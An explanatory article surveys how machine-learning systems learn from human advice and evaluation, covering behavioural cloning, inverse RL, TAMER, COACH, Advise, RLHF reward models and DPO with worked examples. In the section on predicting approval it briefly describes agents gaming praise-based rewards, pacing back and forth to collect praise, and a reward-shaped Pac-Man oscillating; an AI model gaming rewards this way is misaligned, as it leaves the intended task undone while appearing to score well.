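# Learning from human advice and learning from human evaluation

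## What is the difference between advising a learner and evaluating it?

Many machine-learning systems learn partly from people, who can teach them in two broad ways. A person can give advice, by saying or showing what the learner should do, or give an evaluation, by judging how good the learner's behaviour was. That person may be an engineer guiding a robot arm, a paid annotator or an ordinary user of a chatbot. Developers use both advice and evaluation to train robots and language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it), and they have to decide which to ask for because human time is expensive.

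Suppose a user asks a writing assistant built on a language model to draft an email telling a plumber that Thursday no longer works and asking for another day. The assistant writes four paragraphs that include two apologies but don't ask for another day. The user can respond in several ways, and each gives the developer a different kind of training data.

| Signal | What the user does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
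| Demonstration | Ignores the draft and writes the email from scratch | Advice |
| Correction | Cuts the draft to two sentences and adds the missing question | Advice, with an implied judgement |
| Instruction | Types "two sentences, and ask for another day" | Advice |
| Approval or disapproval | Clicks thumbs-down | Evaluation |
| Rating | Gives the draft 3 out of 10 | Evaluation |
| Comparison | Asks for a second draft and picks it over the first | Evaluation |
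| Critique | Writes "far too long, and you forgot to ask for another day" | Either or both |

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study almost exactly this situation in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They stress that the user edits the draft because they need the email, whereas developers usually have to pay annotators to choose between two answers.

We can state the differences exactly using terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A policy, written π, is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. For the assistant, the situation is the request and anything else it can access, such as the user's calendar, and the action is the email. A trajectory, written ξ, is a sequence of situations and the actions taken in them. A robot cleaning a room produces a long trajectory. A single email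 draft is a trajectory of one step, or of several hundred if each word counts as an action.

A reward function scores each behaviour by how good it is. The user has never written theirs down, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) caution in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true one may not exist where tastes are subjective and inconsistent. Developers therefore often train a reward model on human signals to estimate the reward function.

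### What goes in and what comes out

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define four of the signals in this notation:

- A rating takes one trajectory and returns a number, for instance from 1 to 10.
- A comparison takes two trajectories, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and returns an order: ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂ (the first is better), ξ₁ ≺ ξ₂, or a tie.
- A demonstration is a new trajectory from the person, who by assumption acts as an expert. It does not depend on anything the learner did.
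- A correction takes a stretch of the learner's trajectory and returns a change Δξ such that ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ.

The main difference is that ratings and comparisons take behaviour as input and produce a number or an order, while demonstrations and corrections produce behaviour. A thumbs-down counts against one email without showing which others would have been good, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a better one existed. A learner with only evaluations therefore has to try other drafts and see how they are judged. The instruction to write two sentences and ask for another day points directly towards good drafts, and the user could have given it whatever the first draft looked like.

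Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) write in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that evaluation reinforces behaviour only after the learner has shown it, while a suggested action can encourage or discourage behaviour in advance.

Advice can come after the action, so timing does not reliably separate it from evaluation. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) imagine a household robot that has gone to the kitchen to recharge. "You should have gone to the living room" refers to a past action, but it tells the robot where it should have gone, so it is a late command. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) instead divides spoken feedback by time, into "hindsight" comments on past actions and "foresight" guidance about future ones, and treats messages that contain both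 as the most informative.

### Signals that do both

A correction is advice because it supplies a better answer, but it also evaluates the original. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, say that corrective feedback implies the action was wrong and then gives the correct one. "Correct" is often too strong, since a user in a hurry may delete one apology from a drafted email and send the rest. Misra and colleagues allow that the best email may still be far from the edited one, so it is safer to infer only that the new version is better than the old. Read that way, a correction is a comparison in which the person wrote one of the two options. Leaving the draft alone also gives some information. Misra and colleagues record it as an empty edit with a cost of zero, although a user might also send a mediocre draft because fixing it was not worth the trouble.

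Critiques vary more. "Far too long" is only a judgement, "ask for another day" is mainly an instruction, and many comments mix the two. Sumers and colleagues collected such remarks from 104 pairs of people playing a game. One player had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen, picking up coloured shapes of unknown value. The other, who could see the values, watched and then typed whatever they liked. An automatic classifier found evaluative remarks ("Not a good move") in 63% of episodes, descriptive ones ("The light-blue squares are high valued") in 34%, and imperative ones ("Top left would have been better") in only 6%. Teachers mostly described at first and shifted to evaluating as their partners improved. Commands were rare partly because of the game. Sumers and colleagues note that spelling out the best route was harder than saying which shapes were good, whereas it is much easier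 to ask for a missing question in an email.

The descriptive remarks fit neither kind neatly. "I don't like long emails" resembles an evaluation, although it is about length in general rather than a particular draft. But it also applies to emails the assistant has yet to write, so it works much like an instruction.

### Signal, algorithm and data

Discussions of human feedback often run together what the person says, how the training algorithm uses it, and whose behaviour it concerns.

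The table of responses to the plumber email lists only what a person can say, and the developer chooses separately how to use it. For emails that people wrote, the usual method is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when they apply it to language models. For comparisons, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to the human evaluations and then trains the policy to score highly on it.

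Developers follow these pairings by habit and can depart from them. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents a software tool for collecting many kinds of feedback, and points out that a demonstration can train the policy directly or serve as a top-scoring example for a reward model. A correction can also train the policy, or it can become a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred. Misra and colleagues use a single edit in three ways: as an example to imitate, as a preference for the new text over the old, and as a cost that grows with the amount of editing. Najar and Chetouani's survey includes older examples, among them a 1992 program that turned instructions into rewards for the suggested actions, and later programs that used approval and disapproval to adjust the policy directly.

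Signals also differ in whose behaviour they are about. On-policy data come from the learner's own current behaviour. A thumbs-down on a draft the assistant just wrote is on-policy, but an email the user wrote from scratch is not. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback*, Metz and colleagues similarly distinguish feedback on observed behaviour from feedback on hypothetical behaviour. They assume that observed behaviour matches what the policy produces, but do not assume this for hypothetical behaviour.

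Evaluations are usually on-policy and demonstrations usually are not, but this is not a requirement. A person can rate emails that a different assistant wrote last year, and RLHF-Blender's preferred set-up has people judge recordings from a fixed collection. Corrections are partly on-policy, because the draft is the learner's own but the edited version may be something the learner would almost never write. The source of the data affects distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use, which can make a policy perform worse whichever kind of signal it was trained on.

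Suppose a developer switches from SFT on human-written emails to RLHF on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This changes the signal, the algorithm and the source of the behaviour, so better emails alone are no evidence that learning from evaluation works better than learning from advice.

### From the advice taker to language models

The distinction between advising a learner and evaluating it is about as old as the idea of teaching machines. Turing (1950) argued that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number of them given. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing proposed also giving the learner orders in some language through a separate channel, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments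 needed.

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) built a research programme around that second channel. He proposed the "advice taker", a program that people could improve "merely by making statements to it", even if they knew little or nothing about its inner workings. The statements would be in a formal language, probably a form of logic, and the program would deduce from them what to do. McCarthy's guiding idea was that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. He also noticed that people instruct one another mainly by describing the situation, adding a few imperatives to say what they want. The players in Sumers and colleagues' game also gave descriptions far more often than commands.

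Around 1980, Hayes-Roth and colleagues developed the proposal into a general framework and a system that took written rules and heuristics for a card game. Najar and Chetouani write that much of the difficulty was converting advice into something the program could act on.

In interactive reinforcement learning, people guide an agent while watching it learn. In TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person approves or disapproves of the agent's actions as they happen. In other systems, the person suggests the next action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) then reduced the share of the agent's behaviour that people had to evaluate to less than 1%. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from video games and simulated robots, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied the rewards for the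 agent's learning.

Developers later applied the same approach to language models. Pairwise comparisons became so common there that many people use "RLHF" to mean learning from preferences alone, as Metz and colleagues note in their 2024 framework. But annotators still give advice as well as evaluations. Misra and colleagues describe annotators who do anything from writing complete answers to choosing between two.

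Researchers have never agreed on what to call these signals. Bignold and colleagues call both kinds "advice", either "informative" or "evaluative". Najar and Chetouani also count evaluations as advice but exclude demonstrations, because they define advice as what a teacher can communicate without performing the task. Najar and Chetouani use "critique" for a plain judgement of an action, while others use it for a written comment. Metz and colleagues sort signals by the person's intention into evaluative, instructive and descriptive, a scheme close to that of Sumers and colleagues. Two studies that both report on "advice", or both on "feedback", may therefore have tested quite different things.

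### Two intuitions

A common intuition is that judging a task is easier than doing it. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) makes the same case for evaluation, and adds that evaluation may let a learner outperform a person who can demonstrate the task. Bignold and colleagues make a different point, that saying whether an action was right takes less effort than deciding what the right action is.

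Ability and effort don't always go together. Almost anyone has the ability to write to a plumber, and if the draft lacks only one sentence, typing it may take hardly longer than deciding whether the draft deserves a thumbs-down. Misra and colleagues think edits are convenient largely because current models often produce drafts that need only small changes.

Turing had the opposing intuition, that advice carries more information than evaluation. Bignold and colleagues quantify the difference. Picking one action out of n conveys log₂ n bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. With eight possible actions, a suggested action conveys three bits and a verdict of right or wrong conveys one. An email is a choice among a vast number of possible texts, so by this count a rewritten email ought to convey as much information as an enormous number of clicks.

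I would not take the count at face value, because it assumes that the person chooses correctly and that every detail of the choice matters. Much of the wording in a rewritten email is accidental ("Hi" rather than "Hello"), and one example does not show which words the user cares about. Evaluations are also quick. Christiano and colleagues' contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, or 12 to 20 comparisons a minute. A developer needs to know how much each signal reveals about what the person wants per minute of the person's time, and neither intuition answers that.

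## How does a learner turn advice and evaluations into behaviour?

Human feedback, such as a rewritten email or a thumbs-down, affects a learner's behaviour only when a training algorithm uses it to adjust the policy. Most policies today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called parameters. Training changes these parameters to make some actions more probable and others less. Which actions become more probable depends partly on the human signal and partly on how the algorithm uses it. For example, an algorithm can treat the same click of approval as a reward to accumulate or as a vote for the best action, and the learner behaves differently as a result.

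### Copying the demonstrator

The simplest way to use a demonstration is behavioural cloning. The developer records a person at work as a list of pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is the action the person took in it. Training then looks for the parameters that maximise

Σ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the person's action in that situation, and the sum runs over every pair in the recording. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the best policy by this measure is the one most likely to have produced the whole recording. The logarithm also gives small probabilities a lot of weight, so raising the probability of one of the person's actions from 1% to 2% improves the sum as much as raising another from 50% to 100%.

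A language model's actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, describes SFT as teaching the model to imitate a target answer through the probability of each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a user writes the plumber a 40-token email, the developer gets 40 training examples from it. After "Thursday no longer", for instance, the model should predict "works". In each example, the model continues text that the person wrote. When it later drafts an email by itself, it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead it to produce text unlike any the demonstrators wrote. This is why researchers worry about compounding errors in cloned policies.

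The objective has no term for importance, so the greeting counts as much as the question about another day. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report a related result from training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They trained GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, and after one pass through the data it began to get worse at predicting contractors' answers it had not seen. They still made 16 passes, because people rated the resulting answers more highly. Evidently a model can get better at writing what people like to read while getting worse at predicting exactly what a person would write. They also chose the final supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model by its score from a reward model trained on human evaluations, so evaluations influenced even the model that learned only from demonstrations.

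### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer the person's reward function, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour from it. An early version was Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) summarises the algorithm as learning a reward function from a period in which a person controls the agent, then training the agent on it.

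Suppose a person steers a cleaning robot from the kitchen to the hall. The direct route takes 10 steps and crosses three squares of rug, but the person takes a 14-step route around the rug. The learner assumes that the reward depends on the number of steps and the number of rug squares. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and each rug square adds a penalty of c, the total is 10 + 3c for the direct route and 14 for the person's route. The person's choice makes sense only if 14 ≤ 10 + 3c, so c must be at least 4/3. Once the robot has a penalty for rugs, it can look for the path with the lowest total penalty through a room it has never seen, whereas a cloned policy has only learned where to turn in the original room.

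Many reward functions fit the same demonstration. Penalties of 2 and 200 per square of rug both fit, but only the higher one would make a robot walk 50 extra steps to avoid three squares. A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits, since it makes all routes equally good. Algorithms have to narrow the choice with further assumptions, for example about how often people pick a worse route by mistake. Planning also requires the learner to know what its actions will lead to, or to have somewhere to practise. Behavioural cloning requires neither, which is a large part of its appeal for language models.

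### Following directions during learning

A person can also call out directions while the agent is learning from rewards. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, added this kind of advice to Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Without advice, the agent uses these estimates to choose its actions. When the person says "right", the agent immediately goes right, regardless of the estimates, and continues for a set number of steps.

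The name comes from a comparison with physics, in which spoken advice is a push and friction gradually returns the agent to its own choices. The designer sets the friction by choosing how many seconds the advice should last and multiplying that by the number of decisions the agent makes per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with two to eight seconds. The agent also stores the advice for every situation it passes through during that time, and follows it whenever it returns to one of them, until the person gives different advice there.

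In a test game, the agent had to find an injured person and bring them to an exit near a radiation leak. When the agent followed each word of advice for five steps, "down" and "right" were enough for it to finish in 10 steps and earn 102 points in every episode, starting with the first. If each word had lasted only one step, the same route would have needed ten commands. Four words took the agent on a 12-step route that avoided the radiation and earned 100 points. The game's reward function scored this route lower, but the teacher had asked for it. An agent that used advice only to learn faster might have returned to the route beside the radiation.

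Making advice last longer can hurt performance. In another test, a simulated teacher gave correct directions on a random 20% of steps. The agent with long-lasting advice did better at first, then fell behind the agent that followed each piece of advice for only one step, because it followed some directions into walls and kept bumping into them. Krening and Feigh argue that a human teacher would have noticed and said something. That seems likely, but the method then depends on the person continuing to watch.

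### Predicting approval

If evaluation is treated as ordinary reward, with +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", a standard reinforcement-learning agent can learn to collect praise without ever finishing the task, because it maximises total reward over time. For example, if a person praises each step towards a door but forgets to scold steps away from it, the agent earns more reward by walking back and forth than by going through. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that earlier studies had repeatedly found such cycles.

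Knox and Stone's TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much a person will approve of action a in situation s, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up approval over future steps, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive person has already considered an action's consequences before approving of it. Each time the person presses a key to give feedback, the agent corrects Ĥ by a fraction of the difference between that feedback and its prediction. If the person does nothing, the agent leaves Ĥ unchanged, since they may be distracted or absent.

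People take at least a fifth of a second to react, so in fast tasks a key press could refer to any of several recent actions. TAMER divides the credit among those actions in proportion to how likely each was to be the target. The agent also doesn't need to experiment at random, at least in the tasks that Knox and Stone tried. When a person keeps disapproving of an action, the approval the agent predicts for it eventually drops below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries.

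Nine people trained TAMER agents to play the video game Tetris. By the third game, the agents were clearing about 66 lines, while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that Knox and Stone tried took hundreds of games to reach about 30. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent would not improve further. Methods that automatically search for a good policy reached hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Human approval helped the agents learn quickly at first, but how well they could play was limited roughly by what the trainers could recognise and what the simple approval model could represent.

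### Reading approval as improvement

TAMER predicts a person's evaluation from only the situation and the action. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that people's approval also depends on what the learner usually does, and tested this by having online participants train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). They didn't know that the dog followed a script. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round it behaved passably for everyone. The first step of the third round showed how people judged the same behaviour after different histories. The average response was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

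Knox and Stone had expected trainers to raise their standards over time, and chose learning algorithms that could follow a moving target. MacGlashan and colleagues made the changing standard part of the algorithm. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats approval as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average future reward from situation s under the current policy, so the advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual one. Suppose a draft with one needless apology is worth 6 points to the user. If the assistant's drafts are usually worth 4, this draft has an advantage of +2 and the user is pleased. Once the assistant's drafts are usually worth 9, the same draft has an advantage of −3. When the assistant nearly always writes the best draft, that draft's advantage is close to zero, so the user can stop clicking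 without undoing what the assistant has learned.

After each response f from the person, COACH changes the parameters by

α × f × ∇log π(a | s)

where α is a small step size and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes action a more probable. Behavioural cloning moves the parameters in the same kind of direction. It does so for the demonstrator's action and always with a weight of one, while COACH does it for the learner's own action and weights it by the person's approval, which can be negative. Seen this way, the two methods differ less in their mathematics than in where the action comes from.

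MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH it learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned the three simple ones but neither of the two that combined simpler skills, and it tended to lose behaviours it had learned earlier. In one case the trainer had pressed the reward button many times in quick succession to teach the robot to stay still near a ball. When it later stayed correctly and received a single press, it started driving forward, because one press was less than TAMER had predicted and TAMER therefore lowered its estimate for staying. COACH would have treated any praise as a reason to stay more often. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and used the strategies that COACH was built to exploit, so the robot results demonstrate the method more than they fairly compare it with TAMER.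 The experiment with the dog is better evidence that approval depends on what came before.

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's COACH, "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans", is an unrelated algorithm with the same acronym that learns from advice. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) builds on it. In both COACH algorithms a person sends +1 or −1, but in this one the number gives the direction in which to change the action, such as more or less steering, rather than whether the action was good.

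### Treating a verdict as a vote for the best action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, take "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best, without turning them into rewards. Their algorithm, Advise, needs an estimate of how often the person's labels are correct, written C. For each action in each situation, it keeps Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is optimal is then

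C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If the labels are 80% reliable (C = 0.8) and an action has two more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that the action is right is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.94. Each extra "right" label multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so two of them turn even odds into 16 to 1. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips, and the odds stay even no matter how many labels the person gives.

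This formula considers one action at a time. To choose between actions, Griffith and colleagues assume that each situation has only one best action, and they use a second formula that also counts the labels on the alternatives. With four possible actions and no labels on the other three, the action with Δ = 2 gets a weight of 0.64 and each of the others gets 0.04. The agent would then choose it 84% of the time, not 94%, because there are now three alternatives. Labelling one action wrong also makes all the others more likely. Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the agent has worked out from its own rewards, so the more certain source has more influence.

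Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method from 0, for a learner without feedback, to 1, for the maximum possible. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger. Reward shaping, which adds the labels to the game's rewards, scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled half the actions with 80% reliability, Advise was ahead on Frogger, with 0.22 against 0.05, but slightly behind on Pac-Man, with 0.13 against 0.17. Reward shaping also left Pac-Man moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came near.

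The advantage of Advise is that C has a plain meaning. With reward shaping, the designer has to decide how many points a "right" is worth, and nothing obvious about the person or the game determines that number. The main gap in the evidence is that no human took part in these experiments. Griffith and colleagues knew the true value of C because they had set it themselves, and they left open how to estimate it for a real person.

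### What did Advise actually learn from?

The literature contains two incompatible accounts of the Advise algorithm. Bignold and colleagues write that Advise asks the person to recommend an action. They add that Griffith and colleagues compared it with TAMER and found the advice more useful than the evaluations in most cases.

The original paper shows that Bignold and colleagues are mistaken. In *Policy Shaping* the agent acts first and may then receive a "right" or "wrong" label for that action, which is an evaluation. The experiments did not include TAMER. They compared the method with reward shaping and two other techniques that Knox and Stone had tested in later work, and all of them received the same kind of labels. Krening and Feigh and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describe the input as critique, which Krening and Feigh use to mean verdicts such as "good"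 or "bad". The confusion is understandable, because Griffith and colleagues themselves call the labels "policy advice".

The experiment kept the signal the same and changed the algorithm, so it can't show that advice beats evaluation. The change often made a meaningful difference. The experiment also shows that a learner can use an evaluation as if it were advice. The person only says whether the last action was right, and Advise uses those judgments to recommend what to do next time.

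Krening and Feigh came closer to comparing the signals. They gave one simulated teacher a table of correct directions, which it used either to tell the Newtonian agent where to move or to tell a policy-shaping agent whether its last move was right. The Newtonian agent learned faster with advice on 20% of steps than the policy-shaping agent did with evaluations on 98%. They then asked 24 people to train both agents. The participants gave about the same number of inputs to each, but found the Newtonian agent less frustrating and more intelligent, and it earned more reward. However, the agents differed in their algorithms as well as their signals. The Newtonian agent always followed advice immediately, while the policy-shaping agent weighed evaluations against its own experience.

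### Learning a reward model from comparisons

Advise keeps a separate tally of feedback for every action in every situation. That would not work for a writing assistant, which rarely gets the same request twice and can answer it in countless ways. RLHF instead trains a reward model, usually on comparisons between answers, that can score answers no one has judged.

The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x, y). People supply only choices, so training needs an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

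exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Rewards of 2 and 1 give 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance of preferring the first answer. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards.

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, the penalty is 0.31 if the person preferred it and 1.31 if they preferred the second, so choices the model rated less likely change it more.

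Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons more efficiently by asking contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. Because comparisons leave the zero point of the scale arbitrary, the researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. A positive score then meant that the reward model rated an answer above a typical human one.

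### Training the policy on the reward model

TAMER can check the predicted approval of every possible action and take the best. No program can do that for every possible email, so RLHF trains the policy to produce high-scoring answers in the first place. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes answers with higher scores more probable. No person judges these answers, so the policy can practise far more often than anyone could click. The quantity to maximise is the average of

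r(x, y) − λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The second term is a charge for drifting away from that copy. If λ is 0.1 and the policy has made some answer 100 times more probable than it used to be, the charge is 0.1 × 4.6, or 0.46 points of reward. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and also stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

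In InstructGPT, each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score. Much as in TAMER, the policy has no later rewards to plan for, but it has to choose hundreds of tokens before it gets the score. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots, by contrast, had to collect predicted reward over a long series of movements.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. They start from a known result: for any reward function, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ). Reading this backwards, the policy's own probabilities imply a reward for each answer, namely λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term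 cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, training can therefore minimise

−log σ( λ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − λ log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in rewards into a probability.

At the start, π equals π₀ and the formula gives a 50% chance for every comparison. To raise that to 73% with λ at 0.1, the policy has to increase the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's by a factor of about 22,000. If the change falls entirely on a preferred answer of 300 tokens, each token needs to become only about 3% more probable.

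Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The change is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the two in the wrong order. In effect, this is behavioural cloning of the preferred answer combined with training away from the rejected one, so an evaluation works rather like advice, as it does in Advise. DPO is also simpler to run, because the policy doesn't have to write new answers during training. But developers often use it on an old collection of comparisons, which may provide little information about the answers the policy gives by the end. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the usual form of RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

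### Demonstrations first, then evaluations

Developers of language models usually combine the methods, starting with SFT on example answers and then training on evaluations. Comparing drafts is of little use if they are all bad, and SFT produces a model whose drafts are worth comparing. They then typically use that model as the starting point for both the reward model and the final policy, and as the frozen copy in the KL penalty.

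InstructGPT made this sequence well known. A team of about 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for the SFT data. The contractors then ranked answers to 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and the reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Contractors preferred the SFT model's answers to GPT-3's, and the RLHF model's answers to the SFT model's. They chose the largest InstructGPT over the original GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons. These results show that evaluations added something to demonstrations, but they can't show that evaluations are better, since the RLHF model had already learned from the demonstrations.

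The order has survived, but current pipelines have more stages and repeat them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that companies rarely run the sequence just once, and keep updating the comparisons and the reward model as the policy changes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a training report from October, describes two rounds of SFT for the larger model, Super, followed by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example by running the code. Super also had an RLHF stage. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that RLHF for the previous model came after all the training on verifiable rewards, and was used to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. The smaller Lightning model went through SFT and verifiable rewards but not RLHF.

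Super's training ends with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from several specialised teacher models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process. The developers train a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They then train a single student model to match these teachers. The student writes the answers, and the teachers' probabilities show which tokens they would have chosen at each point. This is a form of advice on the student's own behaviour, although it comes from other models rather than a person.

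Models have also taken over much of the human role in the earlier stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how a reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model, was trained. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples that two other models had written. DPO followed, with about 200,000 pairs of answers, and then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) explains where such pairs of answers come from. A 32-billion-parameter model writes one answer, a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes the other, and the developers label the larger model's answer as preferred by rule. A pipeline with both SFT and DPO can therefore contain very little human advice or evaluation.

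## How much does each signal reveal about what a person wants?

For a choice among eight actions, Bignold and colleagues give figures of three bits for naming an action and one bit for a verdict, but these are the most that each signal can supply. A verdict usually supplies less. If the learner thinks all eight actions are equally likely to be right and tries one of them, the answer will probably be "no", which rules out only that action, so the verdict supplies 0.54 bits on average. To get a full bit, the learner has to ask a question to which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Advice can also fall short of its maximum, since naming an action that the learner already thought 90% likely supplies only 0.15 bits.

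Bits measure how much a signal narrows the possibilities, but a signal with few bits can still matter a lot. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language-model training, considers a developer who trains eight versions of a model and keeps one. The choice conveys at most three bits about which answers are correct, yet a single bit can be enough to pick a perfect version over a poor one.

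The same problem arises with language models. SFT gives a model something to learn from every token of an example, while reinforcement learning may give it only one verdict on an attempt of 100,000 tokens. Yet reinforcement learning often improves a model within a few dozen training steps, which is surprising given how few bits it provides. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author calls speculative, suggests that these few bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in SFT concern incidental wording. This explanation assumes that the verdicts are correct and that the model can already do the task some of the time.

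*LILO* (2025), a method for optimising a design using a person's feedback, instead measures signals by how much they help. A single message in ordinary language could help more than 8 to 16 comparisons, especially early on. But the paper notes that it is hard to weigh the effort of writing a message against that of making comparisons.

Only the information a signal carries about the person's reward function matters here. To measure it in bits, a learner needs a theory of how the reward function leads people to give one signal rather than another.

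### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one theory for all the signals. A person who gives feedback has picked one option from a set, and better options are more likely picks. If r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, the probability of choosing c is

exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person's choices follow their reward function. With three options worth 3, 2 and 1 points, a person with β = 0 picks the best one a third of the time, a person with β = 1 picks it 67% of the time, and a person with β = 2 picks it 87% of the time. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

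Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the idea that people settle for a good enough option. If the learner knows only how far the person falls short of the best option on average, the formula gives the probabilities that fit this fact with the fewest further assumptions.

The signals differ in the set of options.

| Signal | Options the person chose from | Behaviour each option stands for |
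|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Emergency stop | Pressing the button or doing nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the whole path |

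The learner knows the options in a comparison because it offered them, but in a demonstration it has to guess what the person's options were, and the guess affects what it concludes. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a robot, "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys the instruction, but a person who wanted that could have said so. The robot can infer that the person probably wanted something else only if it considers what else they might have said.

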